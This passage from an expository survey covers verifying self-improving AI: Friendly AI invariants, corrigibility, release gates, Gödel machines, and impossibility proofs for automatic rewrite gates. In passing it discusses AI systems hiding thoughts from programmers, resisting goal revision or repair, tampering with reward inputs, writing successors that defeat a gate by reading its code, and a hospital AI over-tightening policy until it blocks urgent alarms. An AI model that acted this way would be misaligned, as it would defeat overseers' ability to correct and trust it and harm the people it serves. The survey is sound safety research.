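Yudkowsky extended the idea to mistakes by the programmers. If an AI means to type "friendly" and a stray keystroke produces "frq", it deletes the q and carries on, because it is trying to produce the word it planned. He wanted the AI to treat flaws in its own design the same way. If a typing error in its goals, a faulty line of code or a bit flipped by radiation makes the AI differ from what the programmers intended, it should restore what they intended. A gate built on this principle would check a successor against the programmers' intentions,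 using the written goal as evidence of them.

The drawback is that intentions are much harder to check than code. In one of Yudkowsky's imagined dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. When he changes its goal to making him satisfied with its goal system, it offers to rewire his brain to make him satisfied. Yudkowsky also warned that attaching probabilities to goals is not enough, because if signals can raise or lower those probabilities, the AI may end up pursuing the signals.

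He also wanted evidence that an AI could recover from mistakes nobody had foreseen, since an AI that handles the problems its designers prepared it for may still fail at ones they missed. He described a "wisdom tournament" in which the AI works out what it would have done without some of its knowledge or safeguards. It then looks for a general way of thinking that would have led to the right answer without hindsight. Harder rounds might add unreliable hardware, random changes to its software, false information about ethics and an instinct to kill.

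Running such a damaged copy would be dangerous, and Yudkowsky was not sure how to avoid the danger. His best idea was for the AI to imagine the copy while watching all its thoughts, with one layer of safeguards for problems twice as bad as expected and another for problems ten times as bad. If the first layer ever failed, the programmers should consider giving up tournaments permanently. The method also depends on the AI under examination being honest and understanding itself, since it runs the simulation.

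### The abstract invariant

An invariant is a property that stays the same through a series of changes. Yudkowsky wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that Friendly AI requires "a well-specified abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system". "Abstract" means that the code, and even the terms in which the AI represents its goal, may change as long as the essential property stays the same.

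He thought maintaining such an invariant was relatively straightforward in theory, though his later attempts to prove things about a successor's reasoning ran into serious difficulties. He thought it was harder to choose something good for the AI to do, and hardest to design a framework for the invariant that would not automatically wipe out humanity.

### When the successor has a better model of the world

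An invariant has to be abstract because a successor may understand the world in different terms. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an AI that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the AI adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms as distinct objects, in which case the goal no longer clearly refers to anything.

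Suppose the goal code goes through a list of the atoms in a room, averages their energy and assigns a penalty if the room is too hot or too cold. The successor copies this code exactly, but its model supplies no list of atoms. The code has nothing to average, so it either crashes or returns a default value. If the default is a penalty of zero, every possible state of the room is rated perfect, and the successor has no reason to keep anyone warm. A gate that compared the two versions of the goal code would find no difference. The successor may well predict thermometer readings better than its predecessor did, and lacks only a link between its new model and the old word "atom".

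De Blanc proposed building that link automatically, and tried it on a much simpler case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function gives 1 to the fourth square and 0 to the others. It then discovers the corridor has five squares. If it copied the old function literally, it would stop at the fourth square, one step short of the end.

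De Blanc's program searches for a way to translate states between the two models so that both predict the same moves and sensor readings. The best translation matched the ends of the two corridors. It matched the middle square of the longer corridor to each of the two middle squares of the shorter one with a probability of about one half. Translating the goal this way gives the fifth square a value of 1 and the rest 0, as its designer would want.

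The same translation gives a less clear answer for other goals. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the second of the four squares, which is both second from the left and third from the right. In the longer corridor those are two different squares. De Blanc's translation would give a utility of 1 to the second square and about 0.5 to the third, though neither model contains information about which one the designer meant. De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It requires both models to have a finite number of states and the same sensors and controls, and it takes too much computation for large models.

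Defining the goal by the agent's sensory inputs, such as a reward signal, avoids translation because those inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc objected that people care about the world, and that an agent might manipulate a signal that stands for it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests defining goals by specifications that match objects in whatever model the agent learns. That would work for "atom" only if something in the new model matched the specification.

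*Natural Latents* (2025) gave conditions that guarantee a translation between two agents' concepts, even if the conditions hold only approximately. A gate could in principle accept a new world-model only if every term in the goal met these conditions. However, the theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about what they observe, and a successor with a better model will predict some things differently. A concept such as human welfare also may not meet the conditions.

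### Preserving a mistaken goal

Even a perfect translation of a goal preserves the designers' mistakes. Yudkowsky imagined training an AI to make people smile. It might acquire a goal that it could satisfy by filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Another AI, built to maximise presses of a "reward button", might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward. A gate that compared each successor's goal with its predecessor's would detect neither mistake.

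Yudkowsky's list of ways to wipe out humanity includes a self-improvement method that preserves an invariant with a probability close to 100%, used by people who don't understand what their invariant does. Better verification can therefore do harm, because a perfect gate would preserve the smile goal until a version of the system could act on it. With an unreliable gate, the goal might drift into something else or damage the system before it became powerful. The arithmetic in the previous section treats a long series of faultless rewrites as a success, but this applies only if the goal was sound at the start.

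Designers might miss the mistake in the smile goal even if they examined the goal more carefully before the first rewrite, because a weak AI can make people smile only by pleasing them. The mistake becomes visible only when the AI gains new options, and by then the AI may be able to block a repair.

### Openness to correction and its costs

The specification can therefore require each successor to remain open to correction, a property that researchers call corrigibility. The goal may then change, but only by certain routes, so the gate can no longer require an identical goal. It has to check that those routes still work and distinguish changes that the right people have authorised from accidental ones.

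*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) gives each agent a digitally signed stack of five layers of goals. From top to bottom, these are a safety constitution that nobody can change, a founding mission, the owner's goal, an improvement goal that the agent derives from experience, and the current task. A lower layer may narrow a higher one but not override it. The agent can adopt a new subgoal by itself only if the subgoal stays within the existing goals, adds no permissions, has a measurable test of success and a limit on time or budget, and is reversible. Changing the founding mission requires the owner's approval. Most of the stack can be corrected, but any mistake in the safety constitution is permanent.

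Openness also makes an AI only as good as the people who correct it. Yudkowsky recognised that if a programmer misunderstood the AI and was about to make it worse, the friendly thing would be for the AI to hide its thoughts. He still wanted a young AI never to hide them, because he thought a fault in the AI was more likely and more disastrous than a fault in its programmers. That judgement depends on who the programmers are and whether someone else has taken control of the system.

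The AI may also have an incentive to stop revising its goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considers an agent whose utility function is an approximation that the agent should keep updating as it learns more. The agent might calculate that it would score higher on its current approximation if it stopped the updates. Yudkowsky's design reduces this incentive by making the AI uncertain about its goal, but the AI has less reason to listen to its programmers as it becomes more certain. Once it is 99.99% sure what they will say, it gains little by asking, even though that certainty may come from a wrong model of them.

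A successor might accept instructions without learning from them, so checking that it still accepts them is not enough. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent can keep up its short-term performance while weakening the effect of future correction by changing what it can represent, how it learns or which edits it accepts. A specification that protects openness to correction would have to restrict changes to all three. These are also the parts that a seed AI most needs to improve, so the restriction could slow its progress considerably. *Existential Indifference* (2026) notes that proposals for corrigibility describe the property a safe system should have without proving that this property survives self-modification.

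### Can anyone formalise friendliness?

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that anyone could write the specification. In a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued that even if someone proved a certain kind of AI would always achieve some goal G, the proof might be useless in practice, because nobody knows how to turn the everyday idea of safety or friendliness into a mathematically precise G. He called human values "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and said people mostly grasp them through experience and empathy rather than explicit rules. He expected an AI to learn them best by interacting with people, a method poorly suited to guarantees.

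*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) discusses this problem along with two other obstacles to a proof. A proof would probably need major advances in mathematics, and if it depended on the physical environment, it would also need a formal description of that environment. Goertzel and Pitt proposed improving the odds of Friendliness instead, for example by keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow and involving people closely. Goertzel wanted researchers to build simple systems such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics, and develop a theory from the results before deciding whether to go further.

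Yudkowsky had already suggested a way to specify values without listing them, which was to have an AI act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, where their wishes agree. For example, if Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A would follow his request without giving him what he wants. The invariant would then be a procedure for working out human values, so the values could shift without anyone rewriting the specification. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI would call a programmer or shut down in a controlled way.

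This answers the objection that values shift, but not the objection that they are hard to formalise, because somebody still has to define the procedure exactly. Yudkowsky called his measures of unpredictability and inconsistency in people's wishes ad hoc. Goertzel dismissed the whole idea as "incredibly infeasible". He proposed instead a compact, consistent set of values close to those humanity already holds, but admitted that it was not neatly formalised either.

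Goertzel's experimental approach needs a standard too. People can judge a robot toddler's behaviour informally and write a constitution for a current AI model in ordinary prose, but a gate that screens a million rewrites needs criteria that a machine can apply. An AI with vague, shifting goals might also make the goals it has at one moment permanent, if it decides that a successor with fixed goals would better achieve them.

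The objection is strongest against a complete definition of friendliness and much weaker against narrower requirements, such as a rule that the AI must never act without permission.

### The invariants of a 2026 release gate

Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, wrote a set of these narrower requirements for Antahkarana, an open-source system for running AI agents. A component called the control ring reviews every action that an agent proposes. If it approves, it issues a single-use token for that action, and the parts of the system that affect the outside world will not act without one. Every new release has to preserve six "standing invariants":

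- Every real-world action goes through the control ring.
- The system may make its own policy stricter, but only a person may approve a looser one.
- The system records every decision in a log that reveals tampering.
- The control software works from short digital fingerprints of data, not the data itself.
- A feature costs nothing until someone uses it.
- Developers write the acceptance tests for a feature before they write the feature.

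Soni built a simplified model of how the control ring, the tokens and a human-style supervisor program interact. A checking program examined all 291 reachable states of the model and found none in which an action went ahead without a matching token, a token worked twice, or an agent kept acting after the supervisor had stopped it. To show that the checker could detect failures, Soni broke the model in three ways. The checker caught each failure and found the shortest path to it, which took between four and eight steps.

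According to the summary of results, this 291-state model establishes all six invariants in the original core, but the text describes an exhaustive check of only three properties. Two of those, the single-use token and the supervisor's power to stop an agent, are not on the list above. Some items on the list, such as writing tests first, concern the developers' habits, which the model could not verify.

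The rule about stricter policies relies on a different mechanism. The system can propose changes only in a small policy-rule language that cannot refer to the code that judges the proposals. In one trial, the system lowered the risk score that triggers a notification from 0.80 to 0.59. The change took effect without human approval because it made the policy stricter.

Over six further releases, the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563, and the original checks continued to pass. The later releases include a gate for changes meant to make the AI more capable. It accepts a change only if the change brings a verified gain, passes adversarial tests, and can be reversed in one step. The checker confirmed the gate's logic for all 72 possible combinations of inputs. In a run with a real language model, the gate let a small model improve from 20% to 70% accuracy on held-out test questions. It rejected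 one change that only made the model more confident and another that reduced its accuracy.

Soni acknowledges that the exhaustive checks cover only small models, that all the tests are the project's own, and that the learned components fall outside the proofs. The last limit matters most for friendliness because the control ring relies on a risk score from one of those components. If a harmful action gets a low score, the ring issues a valid token and the action goes ahead without breaking any invariant.

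The invariants also don't require the system to benefit anyone. A hospital AI could keep making its policy stricter until it blocked urgent alarms about patients, and the gate would not need a person's approval at any step.

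## Accepting a rewrite only with a proof

A self-improving system can be designed to reject any rewrite that comes without a proof that it is worth making. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for proofs, but only once it has proved that the rewrite will bring more reward than carrying on as it is.

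### How the Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. Neither has to be very good, because the machine can replace both later.

The proof searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements that it may use without proving them:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory. One example says that the counter that tracks the current instruction goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere.
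- Reward axioms say what each action costs and which inputs count as success. In one example, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input reads "11".
- Environment axioms limit how the world may respond to what the machine does. They may describe the world completely or only give a range of possible probabilities.
- Initial-state axioms give the text of the machine's own starting program. This is not circular, since a program can contain instructions for printing itself.
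- Utility axioms define the overall goal, which is usually the expected total of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life.
- Standard axioms of arithmetic and probability let the searcher draw conclusions from the rest.

The machine can also observe part of its own memory and record, as a new theorem, which bits were there and when.

To find proofs, the searcher tries out many short programs that write proofs step by step. These programs can change a proof only through six instructions, none of which can insert an invalid step. A program that is writing a proof also writes a proposed replacement for the machine's software. The proof has to end with a statement of this form:

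expected utility of switching at time t₁ > expected utility of not switching at time t₁

"Not switching" means continuing with the present software, which keeps looking for other replacements. When the searcher proves such a statement, a small routine checks that there is still time to act before t₁. It then changes one bit from 0 to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to the replacement. The replacement may overwrite everything except a few items that belong to the hardware, such as the clock.

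The machine does not need to calculate either utility exactly, as long as it can prove which is larger. Suppose a rewrite would double the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and take negligible time to install. The machine may be able to prove the rewrite is worthwhile without knowing how much reward the extra speed will bring. Schmidhuber gives an everyday example of an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8:30. The agent can prove that it should change its plans and leave now, and work out the best route later.

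### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proves that any switch the machine makes in this way is "globally optimal", in the sense that starting the replacement now has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. This follows because the expected utility of not switching already includes the chance of finding every possible later replacement, so a proof that switching is better takes those alternatives into account.

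For example, the searcher might find a rewrite that adds 100 units of reward but deletes the searcher. If the machine waited an hour, it would lose 20 units but find another rewrite that adds 150. Waiting would therefore gain 130 units instead of 100, so the machine cannot prove that it should switch now unless its axioms are wrong.

This optimality is narrow because the theorem compares the replacement only with what this searcher would go on to find with these resources. The replacement need not be the best possible program. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite that it can prove useful.

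The theorem assumes that someone can write the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never prove both a statement and its opposite. Consistency is not enough, because an axiom can be consistent with all the others and still be false. For example, the machine might use a false axiom that its memory chips never fail to prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The guarantee holds only if the axioms prove no false statements about switching.

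A single proof is also supposed to cover all later rewrites. When people asked what would stop the second or third rewrite from being destructive, Schmidhuber answered that the machine makes the first one only if it is useful for everything that follows. The expected utility of switching depends on everything the replacement will do, including the changes it will make to itself. But the first proof then has to show that a successor which acts on its own proofs will act well, and Löb's theorem blocks the most direct way of showing this.

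### A guarantee of gain, not of friendliness

The machine measures every improvement by its own utility function, which can be anything its users can formalise. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, calls the goal "arbitrary" and "user-defined", and notes that a rewrite can be optimal even if it destroys the proof searcher. This could happen if the machine earned the most reward by repeating one simple action for ever, as fast as possible. It might then delete most of its software, since running it would slow the machine down.

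The reward axiom about the input "11" has a similar weakness. Suppose the designers send "11" whenever the machine does something helpful. A rewrite that tampered with the input line to produce endless 11s would bring far more reward than helping anyone. If the machine could prove that the tampering would work, it would install the rewrite. The proof would be valid, and the switch would be optimal in the theorem's sense.

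The design protects the goal it starts with. The machine can change its utility function only after proving that the change is better according to the current one, so it cannot adopt a bogus function that gives huge rewards for nothing. In the same way, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to be killed. The design would protect a bad goal, such as keeping hospital beds full, equally well.

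### Why no practical Gödel machine followed

One obstacle is the time it takes to find a proof. Schmidhuber's search method divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, giving more to shorter ones. If some program would find the proof in a certain number of steps, the whole search takes at most a fixed multiple of that number. But for a program of 20 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, the multiple is around 10²⁰. Even if that program needed only 1,000 steps, a computer performing a billion steps a second could take about three million years to complete the search.

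The machine could in principle escape such delays by rewriting its own searcher, which earlier designs with a fixed searcher could not do, but it must find the first useful proof with its original searcher. Designers can help by supplying useful theorems at the start so that the machine does not have to prove them. At the end of his paper, Schmidhuber left open which theorems to supply.

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber later worked on implementing the design, but their work produced no practical system. Yampolskiy described this kind of search as optimal in theory but computationally infeasible. He also reported that the AI researchers Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson had chosen to let their self-programming systems learn by experiment because they considered proofs of correctness intractable. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later program named after the design, also relies on tests.

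The other obstacle is describing the world in axioms. This is easy for a machine that has an hour to find a short route through a known network, because the problem is purely mathematical. A household robot would need axioms about people, furniture and weather that are strong enough to prove that one program will earn more reward than another. A better theorem prover would shorten the search for a proof but would not supply those axioms.

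### A program that defeats any automatic gate

The Gödel machine misses many good rewrites because it cannot prove them useful. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Brian Moser and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every good rewrite and reject every bad one across all programs.

Their proof uses a simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0. It scores 0 if it outputs anything else or runs for ever. A successor q improves on the present version p if it has a higher score. The gate is a procedure V that examines the text of both programs and always stops, with V(p, q) = 1 if it accepts the successor and V(p, q) = 0 if it rejects it.

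Suppose that there were a gate that accepted every improvement and nothing else. Let the present version p be a program that stops and outputs 0, so that its score is 0. The proof then constructs a successor that does the opposite of what the gate expects:

1. For any program text e, write a new program f(e) that runs the gate on p and e. If the gate accepts e, the new program outputs 0. If the gate rejects e, it outputs 1. Writing f(e) only requires pasting e into a template, without running anything.
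2. By the recursion theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, there is a program q that behaves exactly like f(q). In effect, q has access to its own text. When it runs, it therefore asks what the gate would decide about q itself.
3. Suppose that the gate accepts q. Then q outputs 0 and scores 0, the same as p. The gate has accepted a successor that is not an improvement.
4. Suppose that the gate rejects q. Then q outputs 1 and scores 1, which is better than p. The gate has rejected an improvement.

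Both decisions are wrong, so no such gate exists. The proof assumes that the gate stops on every input, because otherwise q might wait forever for its decision.

The argument also works for any other score that depends on what a program does rather than how its text is written, provided that some program scores higher than another. The score could be a robot's average reward, or whether a system treats people well. Instead of outputting 0 or 1, q then imitates the worse program if the gate accepts q and the better one if the gate rejects q. So for any gate meant to accept exactly the friendly successors, there is a program that is friendly only if the gate rejects it.

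This result is close to one that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem states that, for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can always stop and correctly decide whether a given program has it. Once the present version is fixed, "better than the present version" is such a property, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem adds little to Rice's. They add an explicit program on which a given gate fails. The gate fails for a familiar reason, which is that the program's behaviour depends on the gate's decision.

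Schmidhuber argued that Rice's theorem need not be a problem for a real Gödel machine, because the theorem concerns infinite collections of possible inputs and a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime. A program with a fixed, finite memory must eventually stop or repeat itself, so it is always possible in principle to find out which by running it for long enough. But a program with only 300 bits of memory can be in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ different states, too many for anyone to work through.

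The theorem describes the worst case. It shows that every gate makes at least one mistake, but not how often a gate would make mistakes on the successors that a real system proposes. A seed AI sincerely trying to improve itself has no reason to write a program like q, but one with a faulty goal might, and it would be able to because it can read the code of its own gate.

### Searching, flipping coins and keeping secrets

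A system that only needs to find one good rewrite in a list might not have to judge every proposal. Moser and colleagues consider a searcher that always stops, can read the program that generates the list, and must return an improvement whenever the list contains one. They construct a list whose first entry is a new program q and whose other entries are all copies of the current version, which scores 0. When q runs, it checks which entry the searcher picks from this list, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 otherwise.

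If the searcher picks either q or a copy of the present version, its choice is no improvement. If it picks nothing, it has missed q, which scores 1 in that case. Rice's theorem alone does not settle this case, because it concerns classifying all programs, while the searcher only has to produce one example.

Making the gate random does not help. Suppose a gate flips coins and is right with probability at least two thirds on every possible pair of programs. If it always stops, whatever the coins show, it can use only a limited number of flips on each pair. An ordinary program could then try every possible sequence of flips to calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the successor if that probability is at least one half. This program would always be right, which the first theorem rules out. An error rate of one in three is already far too high for a long series of rewrites,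 but the result applies only to gates that must achieve it on every pair, so a gate could still have a very low false acceptance rate on the proposals it actually receives.

Designers could also hide the gate from whatever proposes the rewrites. The program that defeats the gate still exists, but the proposer can no longer construct it directly. The gate may not stay secret, because every acceptance or rejection reveals something about how it works, and a reviewer's comments reveal even more if the proposer sees them. A gate that changes over time can still be defeated, since some program defeats it in each state it can be in.

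The theorems do not cover a gate that asks a person, because a person is not a program that always halts with an answer. People may still misjudge q, but this proof does not show that they must.

The results about gates and searchers, and a positive result about limited tests, have proofs written for Lean, a program that checks mathematical reasoning. The argument about coin-flipping gates has only an ordinary written proof. Lean can check whether the conclusions follow from the definitions, but not whether a program that outputs 1 is a good model of a successor that works well.

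### Rejecting whatever lacks a proof

The impossibility applies to a gate that must be both sound and complete, so a designer can keep soundness by giving up completeness. In one such design, each proposal comes with a proof that it is an improvement. The gate checks the proof line by line and rejects the proposal if any step is missing or invalid. It always stops because the proof is finite, and it never accepts a bad successor as long as its axioms and rules prove only true statements. Such a gate can only reject the program q, and that rejection makes q an improvement, so the gate misses a good successor.

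Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. To confirm that a successor is better than the present version, the gate needs a proof that the present version scores 0. But a program may score 0 because it runs for ever, and running it for any finite time cannot establish that. If every true improvement had a proof, a computer could work through all possible proofs and list every program that never outputs 1, but no computer can produce such a list. If only finitely many proofs were missing, those cases could be added by hand to complete the list, so the gate must miss infinitely many improvements.

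Requirements such as "never transfers money without a signature" cause similar trouble, because they also concern something that must never happen. One unsigned transfer shows that a successor breaks the rule, but no finite run can show that it always obeys. A proof can show this for some programs, but others may always obey the rule even though the gate's system contains no proof that they do.

The builder can reduce this loss by writing only programs that it knows how to analyse. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but the builder doesn't need one, just as an engineer can design a sound bridge without a theory that predicts the strength of any random heap of steel. A programmer can give every loop a fixed limit, so that each program must stop, or divide a large program into parts with simple, provable properties. Yampolskiy notes that programs designed with a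 specific goal avoid the problem with Rice's theorem, and suspects that it may be easier to prove a slightly altered program safe again than to start with an unfamiliar one.

The AI may then have to pass over better designs because they are harder to analyse. Suppose also that the builder limits itself to a programming language in which the gate can judge every program perfectly. If the gate could be written in that language, and programs in it could use their own text, someone could write q in it too and the contradiction would return. The gate must therefore use a richer language than the programs it judges. It may judge a new memory search perfectly, but it cannot perfectly judge every successor with its own gate, and a seed AI needs such successors.

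Proving that a rewrite is an improvement also requires deciding what counts as one. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a system that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. Almost every change makes a system better at some things and worse at others, so the specification has to define how to weigh the gains against the losses. Proving only that the successor keeps certain safety properties avoids this question, but a system that accepted rewrites on that basis alone might become steadily less useful.

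### Bounded tests and a score that misleads

Designers can also recover completeness by changing the measure of success so that a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps, T. A searcher can then run each of a fixed number of proposals for T steps and return the first that scores higher than the present version. It always stops, and it finds an improvement in this bounded score if any of those proposals offers one. The program q is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole searcher, which takes more than T steps. It therefore runs out of time and scores 0.

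Moser and colleagues extend this result to systems that interact with an environment, under strict conditions. The extension requires a finite number of possible actions and observations, a fixed number of moves, a limit on computing time per move, and probabilities and rewards that a computer can calculate exactly as fractions. The searcher can then check every possible course of events, but this may still be far too slow. With ten possible observations per move and 20 moves, it would have to check up to 10²⁰ courses of events for each proposal.

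The guarantee covers only the bounded score, which can rise while the true score falls. Consider ten tasks and a time limit for each. The original program gets every task right but takes slightly too long, so it scores 0 on the timed test. The first rewrite makes one task fast and another one wrong. The timed score rises to 1, and the gate accepts the rewrite, although the program now gets only nine tasks right. Each further rewrite does the same to another pair of tasks:

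| Rewrites accepted | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The same construction works for any even number of tasks, and the true score always falls by half. Every decision is correct by the gate's standard, and none of the programs examines the gate or tries to deceive it. The gate does not detect the loss because it occurs only in answers that arrive after the time limit, which the gate already counts as failures.

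A longer test would expose the decline. If the gate allowed slightly more time, the original program would score 10 and the fifth rewrite 5. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a short time limit for each rewrite and a longer one from time to time. This works if the system has kept an earlier version to return to and the longer limit is long enough. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of the longer tests. For a seed AI, the important effects of a rewrite might take months to appear, so even the longer tests could miss them.

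### Proofs that rest on uncertain premises

A proof can cover everything that a program will ever do, but a proof about the outside world depends on assumptions about that world. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard argues that this makes the certainty of such proofs an illusion. An agent has to assume how likely various environments are before it can infer anything about the future from what it has observed. It also has to assume that its memory of those observations is reliable. Hibbard considers both assumptions arbitrary and concludes that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. He makes an exception for pure mathematics, which does not depend on observations.

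Suppose a delivery robot is considering a rewrite that would make it move faster. The rewrite gains 1 unit of reward on a dry floor and loses 50 on a wet floor, where the robot may fall. If 1% of floors are wet under the robot's axioms, the expected gain is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, and the robot can prove that it should switch. If 3% of floors are really wet, the expected result is 0.97 − 1.50 = −0.53, so the rewrite is a mistake even though every step of the proof is correct.

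Hibbard's worry about memory also applies to the Gödel machine, because the machine turns readings of its own memory directly into theorems. One corrupted bit could therefore put a false statement into a proof. Schmidhuber recognised that all physical hardware makes errors and suggested that a realistic machine should attach a probability to each theorem. Someone would still have to supply the error rates the machine needs to calculate those probabilities.

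Hibbard also cites *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2014) for the criticism that logical reasoning is much less efficient than probabilistic methods in systems that deal with the real world. This is a serious objection to an agent that must prove something before every action, but a weaker one to a Gödel machine, which can act by statistical learning and needs proofs only when it rewrites itself. Its proofs can also be about probabilities, as in the robot example. Even so, if each proof took years to find, the system would fall far behind competitors that rely on tests.

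Supporters of proof had already accepted much of the point about assumptions. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that nobody can be completely sure that a specification captures everything that matters or that a complex proof contains no mistakes. One of its examples is a digital signature scheme that cryptographers published in 2007 with a proof of security. Two years later, other researchers showed that the scheme was easy to break. The cause was an error in a four-page proof.

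On this view, proof is meant to remove errors of reasoning. In *Logic for Safety*, Omohundro (2015) complains that people often misunderstand this in debates about AI, and traces the effort to make reasoning mechanically checkable back to Leibniz in 1677. A checking program can find a faulty step in a signature scheme's proof, but it can't establish facts about the world, such as how many floors are wet. Yudkowsky considered long proofs as reliable as short ones, but added in a 2005 message quoted by MIRI that this holds only if the axioms are consistent, which they might not be.

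Removing errors of reasoning matters more as rewrites accumulate, because each rewrite can introduce new ones, whereas a doubtful assumption shared by all the rewrites is a single risk. Hibbard is right that proof cannot make the assumptions more reliable, but a statistical calculation from the same assumptions carries the same risk and may add new errors with each rewrite.

That reply assumes that the axioms remain as reliable as they were at the start, which is doubtful for a system that searches hard for improvements. If the axioms leave out that processors overheat, a rewrite that runs every processor at full speed will look better than it is. A system that compares millions of proposals by their provable gain will tend to pick the ones that benefit most from such omissions and other errors in the axioms.

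The axioms may also have to describe a very large number of things. A contributor to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, accepts that proving software secure against attack might not be especially difficult. Proving that the software does not threaten anything else is much harder, because the proof must first define every way its actions could harm the rest of the world. A list of forbidden actions would not be enough, because some harmful sequences consist entirely of steps that look innocent individually.

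MIRI nevertheless argued that proof was necessary for something as complex as a friendly AI: "If we don’t prove it correct, it definitely won’t work." The article gives no argument for a claim that strong, and the axioms are so difficult to write that it is hard to see how anyone could prove a whole AI correct. But it suggests a smaller task for an early system with several layers. Its builders might design only the top layer, which controls the others, so that they could prove things about it.

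## Why a system cannot prove that its own reasoning is sound

When a gate demands proof, the builder has to show that its successor will act well without knowing exactly what it will do, because a builder that could work out every action in advance would already be as clever as the successor. The builder therefore has to judge how the successor makes decisions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict anything smarter than themselves. A builder would naturally try to meet it by reasoning that the successor thinks as the builder does, and that the builder's own thinking is sound. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents a builder that relies on formal proof from establishing the second claim.

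### Judging a successor by how it decides

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that checking whether a successor's actions would have good results in each situation it might face works only if the builder can already produce all the successor's answers. They compare a military drone with an artificial general. Existing program verification methods could ensure that a drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but a general running a whole war has to invent strategies that nobody listed beforehand.

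Some rewrites avoid the problem. If a new memory search returns the same results as the old one, only faster, a proof that the two routines agree is enough. The Vingean principle matters when a rewrite changes the system's decisions, as most gains in intelligence would.

The usual mathematical model of a rational agent fits the principle badly. An agent that maximises expected utility calculates the result of each possible action, and the result of building a successor depends on what the successor then does. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces Fallenstein and Soares's survey of this research, gives this mismatch as the reason for studying agents that use formal proofs. With a proof, an agent can cover whatever the successor might do without predicting which action it will choose.

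### A parent, an offspring and two registers

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reduce the problem to a parent agent that may build an offspring with the same goal. Each agent takes an action only after proving that the action achieves the goal. Building the offspring is an action, so the parent must first prove that building it will achieve the goal.

Their example has two registers that each store a number. The two numbers must add up to 8 and multiply to 12, and any other setting brings a heavy penalty. Nine ordered pairs of whole numbers add up to 8, but only (2, 6) and (6, 2) also multiply to 12. The parent could easily solve this puzzle, but the same question of trust arises when the puzzle is too hard for it. Because of the penalty, the parent shouldn't build an offspring that guesses.

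Suppose that both agents use the same proof system, T, which includes ordinary arithmetic. The parent can read the offspring's code and prove several things about it:

- The offspring has only one instruction that changes the registers.
- That instruction runs only after a proof checker has accepted a proof that the new setting achieves the goal.
- The checker accepts only valid proofs in T.

If the checker never accepts a proof, the offspring does nothing. The parent can therefore prove the following statement:

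For every setting, if the offspring chooses it, then T contains a proof that the setting achieves the goal.

But the parent needs to prove a slightly different one:

For every setting, if the offspring chooses it, then the setting achieves the goal.

Both statements are consistent with the Vingean principle, since neither includes a prediction of which setting the offspring will choose. To derive the second from the first, the parent has to show that a setting achieves the goal whenever T contains a proof that it does.

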